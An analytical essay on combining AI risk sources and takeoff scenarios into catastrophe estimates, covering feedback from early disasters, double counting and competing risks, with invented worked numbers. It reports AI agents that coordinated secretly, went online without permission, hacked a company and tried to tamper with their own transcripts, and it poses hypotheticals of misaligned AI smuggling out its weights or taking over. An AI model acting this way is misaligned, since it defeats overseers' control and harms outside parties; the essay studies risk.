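# Modeling AI risk sources and takeoff scenarios that influence each other

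## Risk sources, takeoff scenarios and two ways to combine them

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe usually start from a list of risk sources and a list of takeoff scenarios. Risk sources are the origins of a possible harm, such as a person turning an AI system into a weapon or a system acting against its own developer. Takeoff scenarios are paths from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Forecasters describe a scenario by its speed and by its polarity, meaning whether one project leads decisively or several stay comparable.

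An estimator can combine the lists of risk sources and takeoff scenarios into a numerical risk estimate in two ways. The first is to give each scenario a fixed probability and estimate how dangerous each source would be in it. The second is to put events in order, so that an early disaster can change which scenario follows.

### Four sources of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts severe harms by who or what is at fault. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across most mental work.) The simplest case is misuse, in which a user deliberately directs the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes. For example, in 2025 the AI company Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking operation in which its coding agent did most of the work autonomously.

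Misalignment means that the system itself knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is used loosely here to cover biases left by training as well as deliberate deception. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

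In an accident, neither the human nor the machine intends harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might black out a region by overloading a transmission line that it didn't know needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering can handle most such mistakes, and expect them to cause far less severe harm than misuse or misalignment.

Harm from structural pressure is harder to blame on anyone, because it comes from how several people, companies or AI systems interact, and changing the behavior of any one of them would not have prevented it. Racing is the standard example. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points to the safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, concerned that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. A company that slowed down alone might simply have fallen behind.

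Real cases will often mix these sources. A misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. There is also some disagreement about what belongs on the list. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats races and accidents as amplifiers that make the other dangers more likely and worse, not as sources. Whichever list estimators use, they should count each catastrophe only once.

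### Speed and polarity

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The two definitions can give different results. If a company's systems improved enormously in its own data centers before anyone outside could use them, a takeoff would be under way by Bostrom's definition while economic output barely changed.

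In the economic model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), takeoff begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. In the examples below, a fast takeoff lasts 18 months and a slow one lasts ten years.

Nobody knows which to expect. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all of AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They rely on limited historical data and assume that no other bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Sarma and colleagues also describe people who expect such bottlenecks and think superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI can fully automate research.

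Takeoff polarity can be unipolar or multipolar. In a unipolar takeoff, one project pulls decisively ahead. *AGI and World Government*, from the research group Forethought, describes the extreme version, in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next for the world, including whether to hand power back. A multipolar takeoff is one where several companies or countries stay within reach of each other and none can dictate terms. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) notes that a multipolar scenario can still end with a single dominant power.

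Speed and polarity are separate dimensions. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for instance, uses "intelligence explosion" for explosive growth in capability and "concentrated take-off" for growth that leaves one group far ahead of everyone else. But the two tend to go together. If one company leads its nearest rival by four months, its lead at today's pace is four months of progress. At ten times the pace, those four months would produce as much progress as more than three years do now.

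### What the scenario changes

Takeoff speed matters because fixing problems takes time. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and stop it. Sometimes this is easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Harder cases need investigation, new techniques and perhaps new laws. Shah and colleagues warn that accelerating research would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react".

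A fast takeoff should raise the danger of biological misuse more than that of digital misuse, so its effects are uneven even within a single risk source. In cyberattacks, Chan and colleagues argue, offense and defense could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected person by person. A fast takeoff might also reduce some of the risk, since AI could accelerate safety research, and Shah and colleagues expect to hand a growing share of that work to AI systems.

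Polarity determines who could misuse the strongest system or lose control of it. With many projects near the frontier, there are more sets of weights to steal, more teams that might make a mistake, and more temptation to skip a test because a rival will. A single project removes some of these risks, but whoever controls it, or the system itself if it is misaligned, faces no equal. A single project could be more or less secure than many. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that it would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them with, but might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

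### The fixed-weight method

Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes that hit perhaps a tenth of humanity but allow eventual recovery from existential ones, from which humanity could never recover its potential. A terminal catastrophe is an irreversible outcome of the second kind, such as extinction or a permanent AI takeover, after which no later risks remain. An early harm is a serious AI-related harm that occurs before takeoff ends and that civilization survives, so people can still respond to it. It can affect far less than a tenth of humanity.

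The fixed-weight method estimates the chance of a terminal catastrophe in three steps. List the scenarios. Give each one a scenario weight, which is its probability, so that the weights add up to one. Then estimate the risk within each scenario, multiply it by the weight, and add up the results:

R = Σₛ w(s) × r(s)

Here R is the total risk, s runs over the scenarios, w(s) is the weight of a scenario and r(s) is the chance of terminal catastrophe if that scenario happens. The risk r(s) is itself the sum of the risks from each source, such as misalignment and misuse. These can be added as long as the estimator assigns each possible catastrophe to only one source, because a terminal catastrophe happens only once.

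The weights in this method are exogenous. They come from outside the model, and nothing that happens inside it affects them.

One common way to arrive at r(s) is through a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. (This is different from a "hazard", which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines as a potential source of harm, such as a model that knows how to make a pathogen.) If the hazard rate is a constant λ per month and takeoff lasts T months, then

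r = 1 − (1 − λ)ᵀ

To take an invented example, a fast takeoff with a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for 18 months has a risk of 16.5 percent. A slow takeoff with a rate of 0.1 percent a month still has a risk of 11.3 percent, because it lasts 120 months. If each scenario has a weight of one half, the total risk is 0.5 × 16.5 + 0.5 × 11.3, or 13.9 percent.

### An attack, recorded in two ways

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to help make a pathogen and releases it. Several thousand people die before health authorities contain the outbreak. The risk source is misuse, and since civilization survives, the attack is an early harm. If people also see it as evidence that worse is coming, it is a warning shot.

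Governments might then either halt the training of the most powerful models or decide that the technology is too dangerous for private hands and merge the companies into a national project. The merger need not involve formal nationalization. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a government that monopolized the necessary computing power could create a de facto ban on frontier training anywhere else, with a similar result.

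The fixed-weight method counts the attack under misuse inside the scenarios, and only to the extent that such an attack might have grown into a terminal catastrophe. An estimator who also wants to track survivable harms can list the attack separately with a death toll. In both cases, the weights stay at one half for fast takeoff and one half for slow. The method does not include the halt and the merger as events. They can affect the result only if the estimator had such reactions in mind when choosing the weights.

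The sequential method puts the attack first. The estimator starts with the chance of an early harm, then asks how likely each scenario is with and without it, and only then how likely a terminal catastrophe is, given both the scenario and what came before:

R = Σₑ P(e) × Σₛ P(s | e) × r(s, e)

The variable e is the early history, which here is either attack or no attack. P(s | e) is the probability of scenario s given that history, and r(s, e) is the risk of terminal catastrophe given both. These can be drawn as a scenario tree, a diagram of successive branches whose probabilities are multiplied along each path.

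The attack now appears in three places. It has its own probability, P(e). It changes the probabilities of the scenarios through P(s | e), which accounts for the halt and the merger. It can also change the danger within a scenario, r(s, e). A slow takeoff after an attack might be safer than one without, because laboratories have tightened access to their models. It might also be more dangerous. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility that a severe pandemic would overwhelm governments while hardly slowing AI development.

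The scenario's probability is now endogenous, meaning that other events in the model determine it. Other quantities can be endogenous too. In Tan's model of an AI race, for example, the chance of ruin depends on how fast the players deploy.

The two formulas give the same total whenever w(s) and r(s) are correct averages over the possible early histories. An estimator who revises w(s) or r(s) but forgets to revise the other will count some risk twice or miss it.

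### The arrow can point either way

Feedback here means the effect of an early harm on the probabilities of later scenarios. In a causal graph, where arrows connect variables from cause to effect, feedback would be an arrow from early harm to takeoff scenario. A braking response to the harm makes fast takeoff less likely, and a racing response makes it more likely.

Such an attack could plausibly lead to either restraint or a faster race. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical attack almost identical to this one. Politicians who already worried about superintelligence might use the disaster to push through a ban. But AI companies might argue that the real danger is bad actors, and that they must rush to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. The LessWrong post predicts something close to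 the second reaction, partly because investigators might never establish that AI had helped to make the pathogen. Tan's model also gives little reason to hope for restraint. As long as the winner of the race takes nearly everything, a warning shot does not remove the pressure to deploy first, and if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's, the race speeds up.

A merger moves the domestic industry toward a single project almost by definition, but it is harder to tell than with the other responses whether it would speed development up or slow it down. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* suggests that a government that had centralized development to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. But China might try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

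Whether an attack raises or lowers the probability of fast takeoff can therefore depend on how governments respond. Suppose that probability is 50 percent without an attack, 20 percent after an attack and a halt, and 70 percent after an attack and a merger. An attack then lowers the probability to 32.5 percent if governments have a 75 percent chance of choosing the halt over the merger, but raises it to 57.5 percent if that chance is only 25 percent.

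## How fixed scenario weights double count or miss risk

Fixed scenario weights give the correct total risk if the scenarios cover every possible future without overlapping, and if both the weights and the risk assigned to each scenario already average over the disasters that might come first. This follows from the law of total probability, and it holds no matter how strongly early disasters affect later events.

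Errors come from the scenario weights that forecasters supply and from how people use them. Forecasters may assume that nothing goes badly wrong before takeoff when they set the weights. People may then use the weights to work out how much of the total risk comes from misuse and how much from misalignment, or to estimate the effect of a policy that itself changes how often disasters happen.

### A worked example

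Suppose that, before takeoff, misuse of AI causes a terminal catastrophe in 2 percent of futures, a survivable disaster in 20 percent, and neither in the other 78 percent. If civilization survives, takeoff is either fast or slow, and a misaligned AI takes over in 40 percent of fast takeoffs and 10 percent of slow ones.

Without a disaster, fast takeoff has a probability of 0.5. After a disaster, the probability falls to 0.2 if governments brake and rises to 0.8 if they race. The disaster causes these shifts, which is a stronger assumption than that a forecaster would revise the odds after hearing about a disaster. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

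In an undisturbed world, the takeover risk is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10, or 25 percent. The fixed-weight method applies this risk to all futures that survive misuse, so its total risk of terminal catastrophe is 2 + 0.98 × 25, or 26.5 percent.

With feedback, takeover risk must be calculated separately for the 20 percent of futures that include a disaster. Under braking, the risk in those futures is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10, or 16 percent. Under racing, it is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10, or 34 percent.

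| Early history | Probability | Takeover risk, fixed weights | Takeover risk, braking | Takeover risk, racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal misuse | 2% | none | none | none |
| Survivable disaster | 20% | 25% | 16% | 34% |
| Neither | 78% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Total risk, misuse included** | | **26.5%** | **24.7%** | **28.3%** |

The fixed-weight total is therefore 1.8 points too high under braking and 1.8 points too low under racing. The size of the error follows a simple formula:

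error = d × (q − p) × (F − S)

Here d is the probability of a survivable disaster, p and q are the probabilities of fast takeoff without and with such a disaster, and F and S are the takeover risks in fast and slow takeoff. Under racing this gives 0.2 × 0.3 × 30 points, or 1.8 points. If any of the three factors is close to zero, fixed weights cause little error. Someone who thinks slow takeoff is just as dangerous as fast takeoff, for instance, can ignore which of them a disaster makes more likely.

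An error of 1.8 points is small compared with the disagreements among people who estimate AI risk, but the example uses fairly mild numbers. If survivable disasters had a 60 percent probability and shifted the probability of fast takeoff by 40 points, and the two takeoffs differed in risk by 60 points, the error would be 14.4 points.

### Weights that already include the disaster

A forecaster can get the exact total for racing without mentioning a disaster if the takeoff weights already include its effect. Fast takeoff happens in 55 percent of all futures: 39 percent from half of the 78 percent with no misuse catastrophe, and 16 percent from four-fifths of the 20 percent with a disaster. Slow takeoff happens in 43 percent, and the remaining 2 percent never reach takeoff. The total is therefore 2 + 0.55 × 40 + 0.43 × 10, or 28.3 percent. Under braking, fast takeoff has a weight of 43 percent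 and slow takeoff 55 percent, so the total is 24.7 percent.

In general, the correct weight and the correct risk for a scenario s are averages over the possible early histories e:

w(s) = Σₑ P(e) × P(s | e)

r(s) = Σₑ P(e | s) × r(s, e)

The average for r(s) is easy to get wrong because it weights each history by P(e | s), how often that history precedes scenario s, which can be very different from how often the history occurs overall. In the racing case, a disaster precedes 16 of every 55 fast takeoffs (29 percent) but only 4 of every 43 slow ones (9 percent). This difference doesn't matter as long as the takeover risk in a fast takeoff is 40 percent whatever came before, but it does once a disaster also changes how dangerous a fast takeoff is.

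### Numbers for an undisturbed world

Some surveys explicitly ask forecasters to leave disasters out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and estimate when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Combining 1,714 answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

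The condition makes sense in a survey about what is technically feasible. But if a modeler used dates like these to set scenario weights and put a pandemic caused by misuse earlier in the same model, the weights would be based on the assumption that the pandemic never happened.

Models of particular attacks have a similar weakness. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defense. But defenders adapt and attackers change tactics. Modelers could include these reactions, but each one requires more numbers, and there is little evidence to base them on. Nobody knows even the one extra number that the example above needed, the probability of fast takeoff after a disaster.

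Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem. When researchers estimate how many patients will have a complication, some patients die of something else first. A common method drops those patients from the count and assumes they would have faced the same risk as everyone who remained. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that the result describes "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist." Undisturbed scenario weights rest on a similar assumption, that a world hit by a disaster faces the same later risks as a world that escaped one.

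Medicine also has a model for an early harm that people can survive, called the illness-death model. It has separate hazard rates for falling ill, for dying without having fallen ill, and for dying after falling ill. An early AI disaster corresponds to the illness and a takeover to the death.

Alvares, Haneuse and colleagues (2018), in *SemiCompRisks*, present software for fitting such models and illustrate it with stem cell transplants. The illness is acute graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. They simulated outcomes for 9,651 patients, using estimates from real transplants. Of the patients who developed the disease, about 52 percent died within a year, compared with 35 percent of the others. Applying the 35 percent rate to everyone would miss about 3 deaths per hundred patients.

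Their software can also make the death rate after illness depend on how long ago the illness began. A model of AI risk might need a similar feature, because a halt that governments impose within a month of an attack may not last for three years. The worked example leaves out timing and treats each response as permanent.

### Risk that corrected weights still miss

So far, a disaster has changed only which takeoff follows, but it could also make a given takeoff more dangerous. Suppose that in the racing case, laboratories rush to build defenses and skip safety tests, so that the takeover risk in a fast takeoff after a disaster is 60 percent instead of 40 percent. The takeover risk after a disaster is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10, or 50 percent, and the total rises to 31.5 percent.

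Suppose an estimator corrects the scenario weights for feedback, to 55 percent fast and 43 percent slow, but keeps the takeover risks from the undisturbed world. The resulting estimate is 28.3 percent, still 3.2 points too low. Correcting the weights removed only 1.8 points of the error.

Correcting only the risk doesn't work either. The true average risk in a fast takeoff is now 45.8 percent, because 39 of every 55 fast takeoffs have a risk of 40 percent and the other 16 have a risk of 60 percent. Combining that figure with even weights gives a total of 29.4 percent.

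An estimator who revises both can still get the wrong total by using the overall share of futures with disasters to weight the risk in a fast takeoff. Racing makes disasters more common before fast takeoffs than in futures generally, so the 60 percent figure should get a weight of 16/55 and the 40 percent figure the rest. Disasters happen in 20 of the 98 percent of futures that survive misuse, and using 20/98 as the weight instead puts the risk in a fast takeoff at 44.1 percent and the total at 30.5 percent, which is a percentage point too low.

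### Competing risks

A more basic mistake is to add the 2 percent for misuse to the 25 percent for takeover and report 27 percent. This total is half a percentage point too high because it also applies the 25 percent to futures in which misuse has already ended civilization, where a takeover can't happen.

This is a problem of competing risks. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a man who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer. A patient's "net" risk from the cancer is the chance that it would kill him if nothing else could kill him first, while his "crude" risk is the chance that it will kill him when heart disease might do so first.

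In the fixed-weight version of the example, takeover has a net risk of 25 percent and a crude risk of 24.5 percent. Crude risks, unlike net risks, add up to the correct total because each future ends in only one way. The difference hardly matters when risks are small, but it grows quickly as they increase. If misuse ended civilization in half of all futures and takeover risk in the rest were 80 percent, the net risks would add up to 130 percent, but the true total would be 90 percent.

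The crude risks also depend on which danger comes first. If takeover came before misuse, and the two were otherwise unrelated, takeover would account for 25 of the 26.5 points and misuse for 1.5, even though only the timing of the two dangers had changed.

Crude risks can be misleading measures of progress. Suppose a government eliminated terminal misuse. The crude risk of takeover would rise from 24.5 to 25 percent because more futures would last long enough to face a takeover, even though no AI system had become more dangerous. Young and colleagues distinguish a treatment's total effect on a disease, which includes changes like this one, from its direct effect, which excludes anything that passes through the competing event.

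A survivable disaster is not a competing event, since a takeover can still follow it. Correcting for competing risks lowers the estimate from 27 to 26.5 percent but therefore does not account for feedback. Under racing, the true figure is 28.3 percent, so the correction makes the estimate less accurate.

### Counting the same future twice

In the racing case, 6.8 percent of all futures contain a survivable disaster followed by a takeover. These futures involve both misuse and misalignment, so an analyst breaking the total down by source has to decide where to count them.

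One approach is to count each future under every source present in it. Misuse then gets the 2 percent of futures that it ends directly plus these 6.8 percent, for a total of 8.8 percent. Misalignment gets the 19.5 percent of futures in which a takeover happens without any earlier disaster plus the same 6.8 percent, for a total of 26.3 percent. The two add up to 35.1 percent, although the true total is 28.3 percent.

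Double counting could easily happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. A biosecurity team might estimate the chance of a catastrophe that starts with misuse, and an alignment team the chance of one that ends in an AI takeover. Even if both estimates were exactly right, a reader who added them would double count the 6.8 percent of futures that fit both descriptions.

Futures like these are plausible. The forum post *Combination existential risks* describes a moderately superhuman AI that orders a virus from a laboratory, which makes it without realizing that the virus could wipe out humanity. The catastrophe requires both the misaligned AI and the careless laboratory. In another example, climate change causes international tensions, which lead to an AI arms race that ends in the deployment of a misaligned superintelligence.

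Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when a disease has several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases a year per 100,000. If they only drank there would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they only smoked there would be 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because cases that need both smoking and drinking count toward each, and the sum can grow without limit as the number of contributing causes increases.

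Forgetting this can also lead people to dismiss a real danger. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40 percent of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40 percent was left for workplace exposures to explain. Rothman and Greenland call this reply a fallacy, because one case of cancer can have several causes. It would be just as wrong to argue that misalignment must be a minor risk because misuse and racing already account for most catastrophes.

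### Any division is a convention

An analyst can avoid double counting by using a rule that assigns each shared future only once. But the many possible rules give very different answers. All of the following add up to 28.3 percent in the racing case.

| Rule for futures with a disaster and then a takeover | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assign them to whichever source acted first | 8.8% | 19.5% |
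| Assign them to whichever source ended civilization | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Split them evenly | 5.4% | 22.9% |
| Charge misuse only for the takeovers that disasters add | 3.8% | 24.5% |

In the last row, the rule attributes 1.8 points of takeover risk to misuse, on top of the 2 points from terminal misuse. Without any disasters, 25 percent of those 20 percent of futures would have ended in takeover, which is 5 points. With disasters and racing, takeover accounts for 6.8 points, and the rule attributes the difference to misuse.

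No fact about the world makes one of these rules correct. Rothman and Greenland explain why with the example of yellow shanks, a trait that some chickens develop if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, only one of which is susceptible, will think the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn will think the trait comes from diet. Every case needs both the genes and the corn, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to split the credit between the two.

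*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 contest essay, uses a rule of this kind. It sorts existential catastrophes into two mutually exclusive groups by whether humans lost control of an AI system. Mixed cases, such as a misaligned AI that damages public reasoning until a nuclear war breaks out, count as loss of control. The essay estimates 5.7 percent for loss of control and 6.0 percent for everything else, which add up to 11.7 percent without double counting.

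But the essay also argues that, since the two numbers are about equal, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to catastrophes that don't involve loss of control. Filing the mixed cases in the other group would make this argument look stronger but leave the total at 11.7 percent.

One way to avoid choosing a rule is to list the shared futures separately, as 2 percent misuse alone, 19.5 percent misalignment alone and 6.8 percent both. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* similarly assigns weights to classes of "causal pies", sets of causes that together are enough to produce a case of disease, and the weights add up to exactly 100 percent.

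Even a clean breakdown shows only where risk sources were present, and they may not have done harm there. In the braking case, 3.2 percent of futures have a disaster followed by a takeover. Classifying futures by which sources were present would attribute all of these takeovers to misuse. But without the disasters, takeovers would have happened in 5 percent of futures, so misuse made takeover less likely.

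A source's share of the risk also isn't the amount by which removing that source would lower the total. In the racing case, removing misuse would lower the total from 28.3 to 25 percent, a drop of 3.3 points. Removing takeover risk would lower it to 2 percent, a drop of 26.3 points. Together the drops come to 29.6 points, more than the total risk. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example with 35 cases of lung cancer among a thousand people exposed to both smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to more than 35 because 21 of the cases required both exposures, so removing either one would prevent them.

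Some people use such percentages only to summarize what they know. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives the example of breast cancer, where the major risk factors account for about 25 percent of cases and some writers have inferred that the other 75 percent is not understood. That inference does not involve removing the risk factors, but anyone who wants to remove a cause needs to compare the world with it to the world without it.

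### What a policy would change

Suppose a government could prevent every survivable misuse disaster, perhaps by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to the most dangerous AI models. To keep the effects separate, assume that this does nothing about terminal misuse.

Under fixed weights, preventing disasters has no effect on the risk of a terminal catastrophe, which stays at 26.5 percent because disasters never influenced it. With feedback, preventing disasters leaves every surviving future with the undisturbed takeover risk of 25 percent, so the total is again 26.5 percent. The policy therefore lowers the total by 1.8 points, from 28.3 percent, if governments would have responded to disasters by racing, and raises it by 1.8 points, from 24.7 percent, if they would have responded by braking.

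These figures cover only terminal catastrophes and leave out the disaster's own victims. An attack that killed a million people would change them only through its effect on takeoff. Preventing mass death is worth doing for its own sake, so the braking result does not justify letting a disaster happen.

The reduction in risk comes from the braking, and governments could brake without waiting for an attack that kills people, so this does not show that a disaster would be useful. If governments braked in every future, the probability of fast takeoff would be 0.2 throughout and the total risk would be 17.7 percent, which is 7 percentage points lower than if they brake only after a disaster.

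The next table compares several policies. It assumes that when a policy prevents misuse, the future continues as if no misuse had occurred.

| Policy | Fixed weights | Braking | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| Prevent all survivable disasters | 26.5% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Prevent all terminal misuse | 25.0% | 23.2% | 26.8% |
| Ensure that governments brake after a disaster | 26.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
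| Halve the takeover risk in fast takeoff | 16.7% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Fixed weights give some correct results. Preventing terminal misuse is worth 1.5 points in all three columns, and making fast takeoff safer is by far the best policy in each. But the value of making fast takeoff safer ranges from 8.6 points under braking to 11 points under racing, because fast takeoffs are more common when governments race.

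Racing changes the ranking of the other policies. With fixed weights, preventing terminal misuse is worth 1.5 points and preventing survivable disasters is worth nothing. Under racing, preventing survivable disasters is slightly better, at 1.8 points. A plan that would make governments brake instead of race is worth 3.6 points, even though it prevents no disasters. A fixed-weight model would give this plan no value because it leaves out the government response that the plan changes.

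Jackson and colleagues argue that different questions may need different models. One model might be good at judging whether a risk has crossed a threshold, while another is better at comparing ways to reduce it. They also suggest that models with very different totals can still be useful if they agree on which measures work best. In this example, the fixed-weight total is within two points of the truth under either response, which would be good enough for most thresholds, but the model gets the value of preventing disasters wrong in both cases.

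### Do the responses cancel out?

A defender of fixed weights could reply that feedback complicates the model without changing its result, because nobody knows whether governments would respond to a disaster by slowing AI development or speeding it up. If the two are equally likely, the average probability of fast takeoff after a disaster is 0.5, the same as without one. The average takeover risk is then 25 percent, and the total is again 26.5 percent.

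This is correct for someone who wants only today's total and believes that the odds are even. But after a disaster, the takeover risk will be either 16 or 34 percent, depending on how governments respond, and people can act once they see which response is happening. Suppose a government has emergency controls that would halve the takeover risk but are so expensive that it would use them only if the risk exceeded 30 percent. In a fixed-weight model, the risk after a disaster is 25 percent, so the controls appear unnecessary. In a model with feedback, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster followed by racing, which raises the risk to 34 percent. Using the controls then would lower the total by 1.7 points, to 24.8 percent, but only if someone had prepared them beforehand.

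An even split between racing and braking also leaves room to influence the response. Each shift of 10 percentage points in probability from racing to braking lowers the total by 0.36 points. If diplomats could make braking certain, the total would fall by 1.8 points.

Pearce and Greenland show how averages can conceal this kind of dependence. They imagine a study with two participants. One falls ill after either of two exposures, and the other only after both together. Each exposure alone makes half of the participants ill, and both together make everyone ill. The exposures seem to act independently because their separate effects add up to the combined effect, even though the second participant's illness requires both.

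The cancellation also holds only if the chances of braking and racing balance and the danger within each takeoff scenario stays the same. If a disaster raises the takeover risk in a fast takeoff from 40 to 60 percent under either response, the risk after a disaster is 20 percent with braking and 50 percent with racing. These average 35 percent, which brings the total risk to 28.5 percent even though the two responses are equally likely.

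## Scenario trees and chains of probabilities

The most detailed fixed-weight model is the scenario tree in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, the contest essay that found nearly equal risks from loss of control and from everything else. The tree has 16 end points. Other estimates use a chain, which is a list of steps that must all happen for an outcome to occur. The best-known chain, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, ends in a takeover by misaligned AI. Another chain, from 2023, ends in AI that can do almost all human work, and includes the chance that wars, pandemics or regulation interrupt development.

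### The 2023 scenario tree

The essay first estimates the chance of any AI catastrophe, given that AGI exists by 2070. In May 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be responsible if such a catastrophe happened. Multiplying the two gives 17 percent. The essay then divides by 65 percent, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get 26 percent.

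That division works only if AGI must arrive by 2070 for AI to cause such a catastrophe. An AGI built in 2080 could cause one in 2090, which would count toward the 17 percent, so 26 percent is somewhat too high. But the Metaculus questions count only deaths, while the essay's list of catastrophes includes permanent totalitarian rule, which might kill far fewer people.

The tree divides the 26 percent among scenarios. It branches first on competition, which counts as intense if companies or countries try to win at all costs for more than a year. It then branches on takeoff speed, polarity and alignment.

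| Competition | Takeoff | Unipolar | Misaligned, if unipolar | Misaligned, if multipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense (60%) | Fast (50%) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Intense (60%) | Slow (50%) | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Mild (40%) | Fast (30%) | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Mild (40%) | Slow (70%) | 50% | 50% | 55% |

The most likely of the 16 end points combines intense competition, slow takeoff, several comparable projects and misaligned AI. Its probability is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65, or 13.7 percent.

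Adding up the end-point probabilities gives 42 percent for fast takeoff, 50 percent for unipolar and 64 percent for misaligned AI. The essay gives 40, 54 and 64 percent, which are plain averages of the branch numbers, not weighted by how likely each branch is. For example, its 40 percent for fast takeoff is the average of 50 percent under intense competition and 30 percent under mild competition, even though intense competition is more likely. For misalignment, both methods round to 64. The later steps weight each end point by its probability, so this error should not affect the final results.

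Every branch assumes that an AI catastrophe happens, so 42 percent is the share of catastrophes that come with a fast takeoff, which can be very different from the chance of a fast takeoff. If fast takeoffs were twice as likely as slow ones to end in catastrophe, a 42 percent share would imply that only 27 percent of takeoffs are fast. Using the 42 percent as a scenario weight and multiplying it by the risk in a fast takeoff would therefore count the extra danger twice. The essay may not always keep the two apart, because its reasons for the branch numbers mostly apply to the world in general and not just to cases that end in catastrophe. One such reason is that a slow takeoff under intense competition should produce several superintelligences.

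The next step divides the catastrophes at each end point into those that involve losing control of an AI system and those that don't. The share involving loss of control is highest, at 70 percent, when competition is intense, takeoff is fast and several misaligned systems exist. It is only 1 percent when competition is mild, takeoff is slow and a single project has an aligned system. Weighted across the tree, loss of control accounts for 35 percent of catastrophes.

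The last step estimates the share of catastrophes that civilization could not recover from. For loss of control, this share averages about 63 percent and reaches 80 percent at some end points. For other catastrophes, it averages about 35 percent and ranges from 20 to 55 percent, on the reasoning that people who still control their AI systems can limit the damage. Multiplying everything by 26 percent gives the final results.

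| Outcome, given AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

The essay checks its 11.7 percent against Metaculus, whose forecasters gave a 68 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 percent of humanity. Multiplying this by the 17 percent gives about 12 percent. But the 11.7 percent, unlike the 17 percent, assumes AGI by 2070. The matching figure would be 68 percent of 26 percent, or about 18 percent, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

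### After a recoverable catastrophe

Recoverable catastrophes make up more than half of the total in this tree, and at the Metaculus threshold each would kill some 800 million people. Yet a future that suffers one faces no further risk from AI, because the tree allows only one catastrophe per future.

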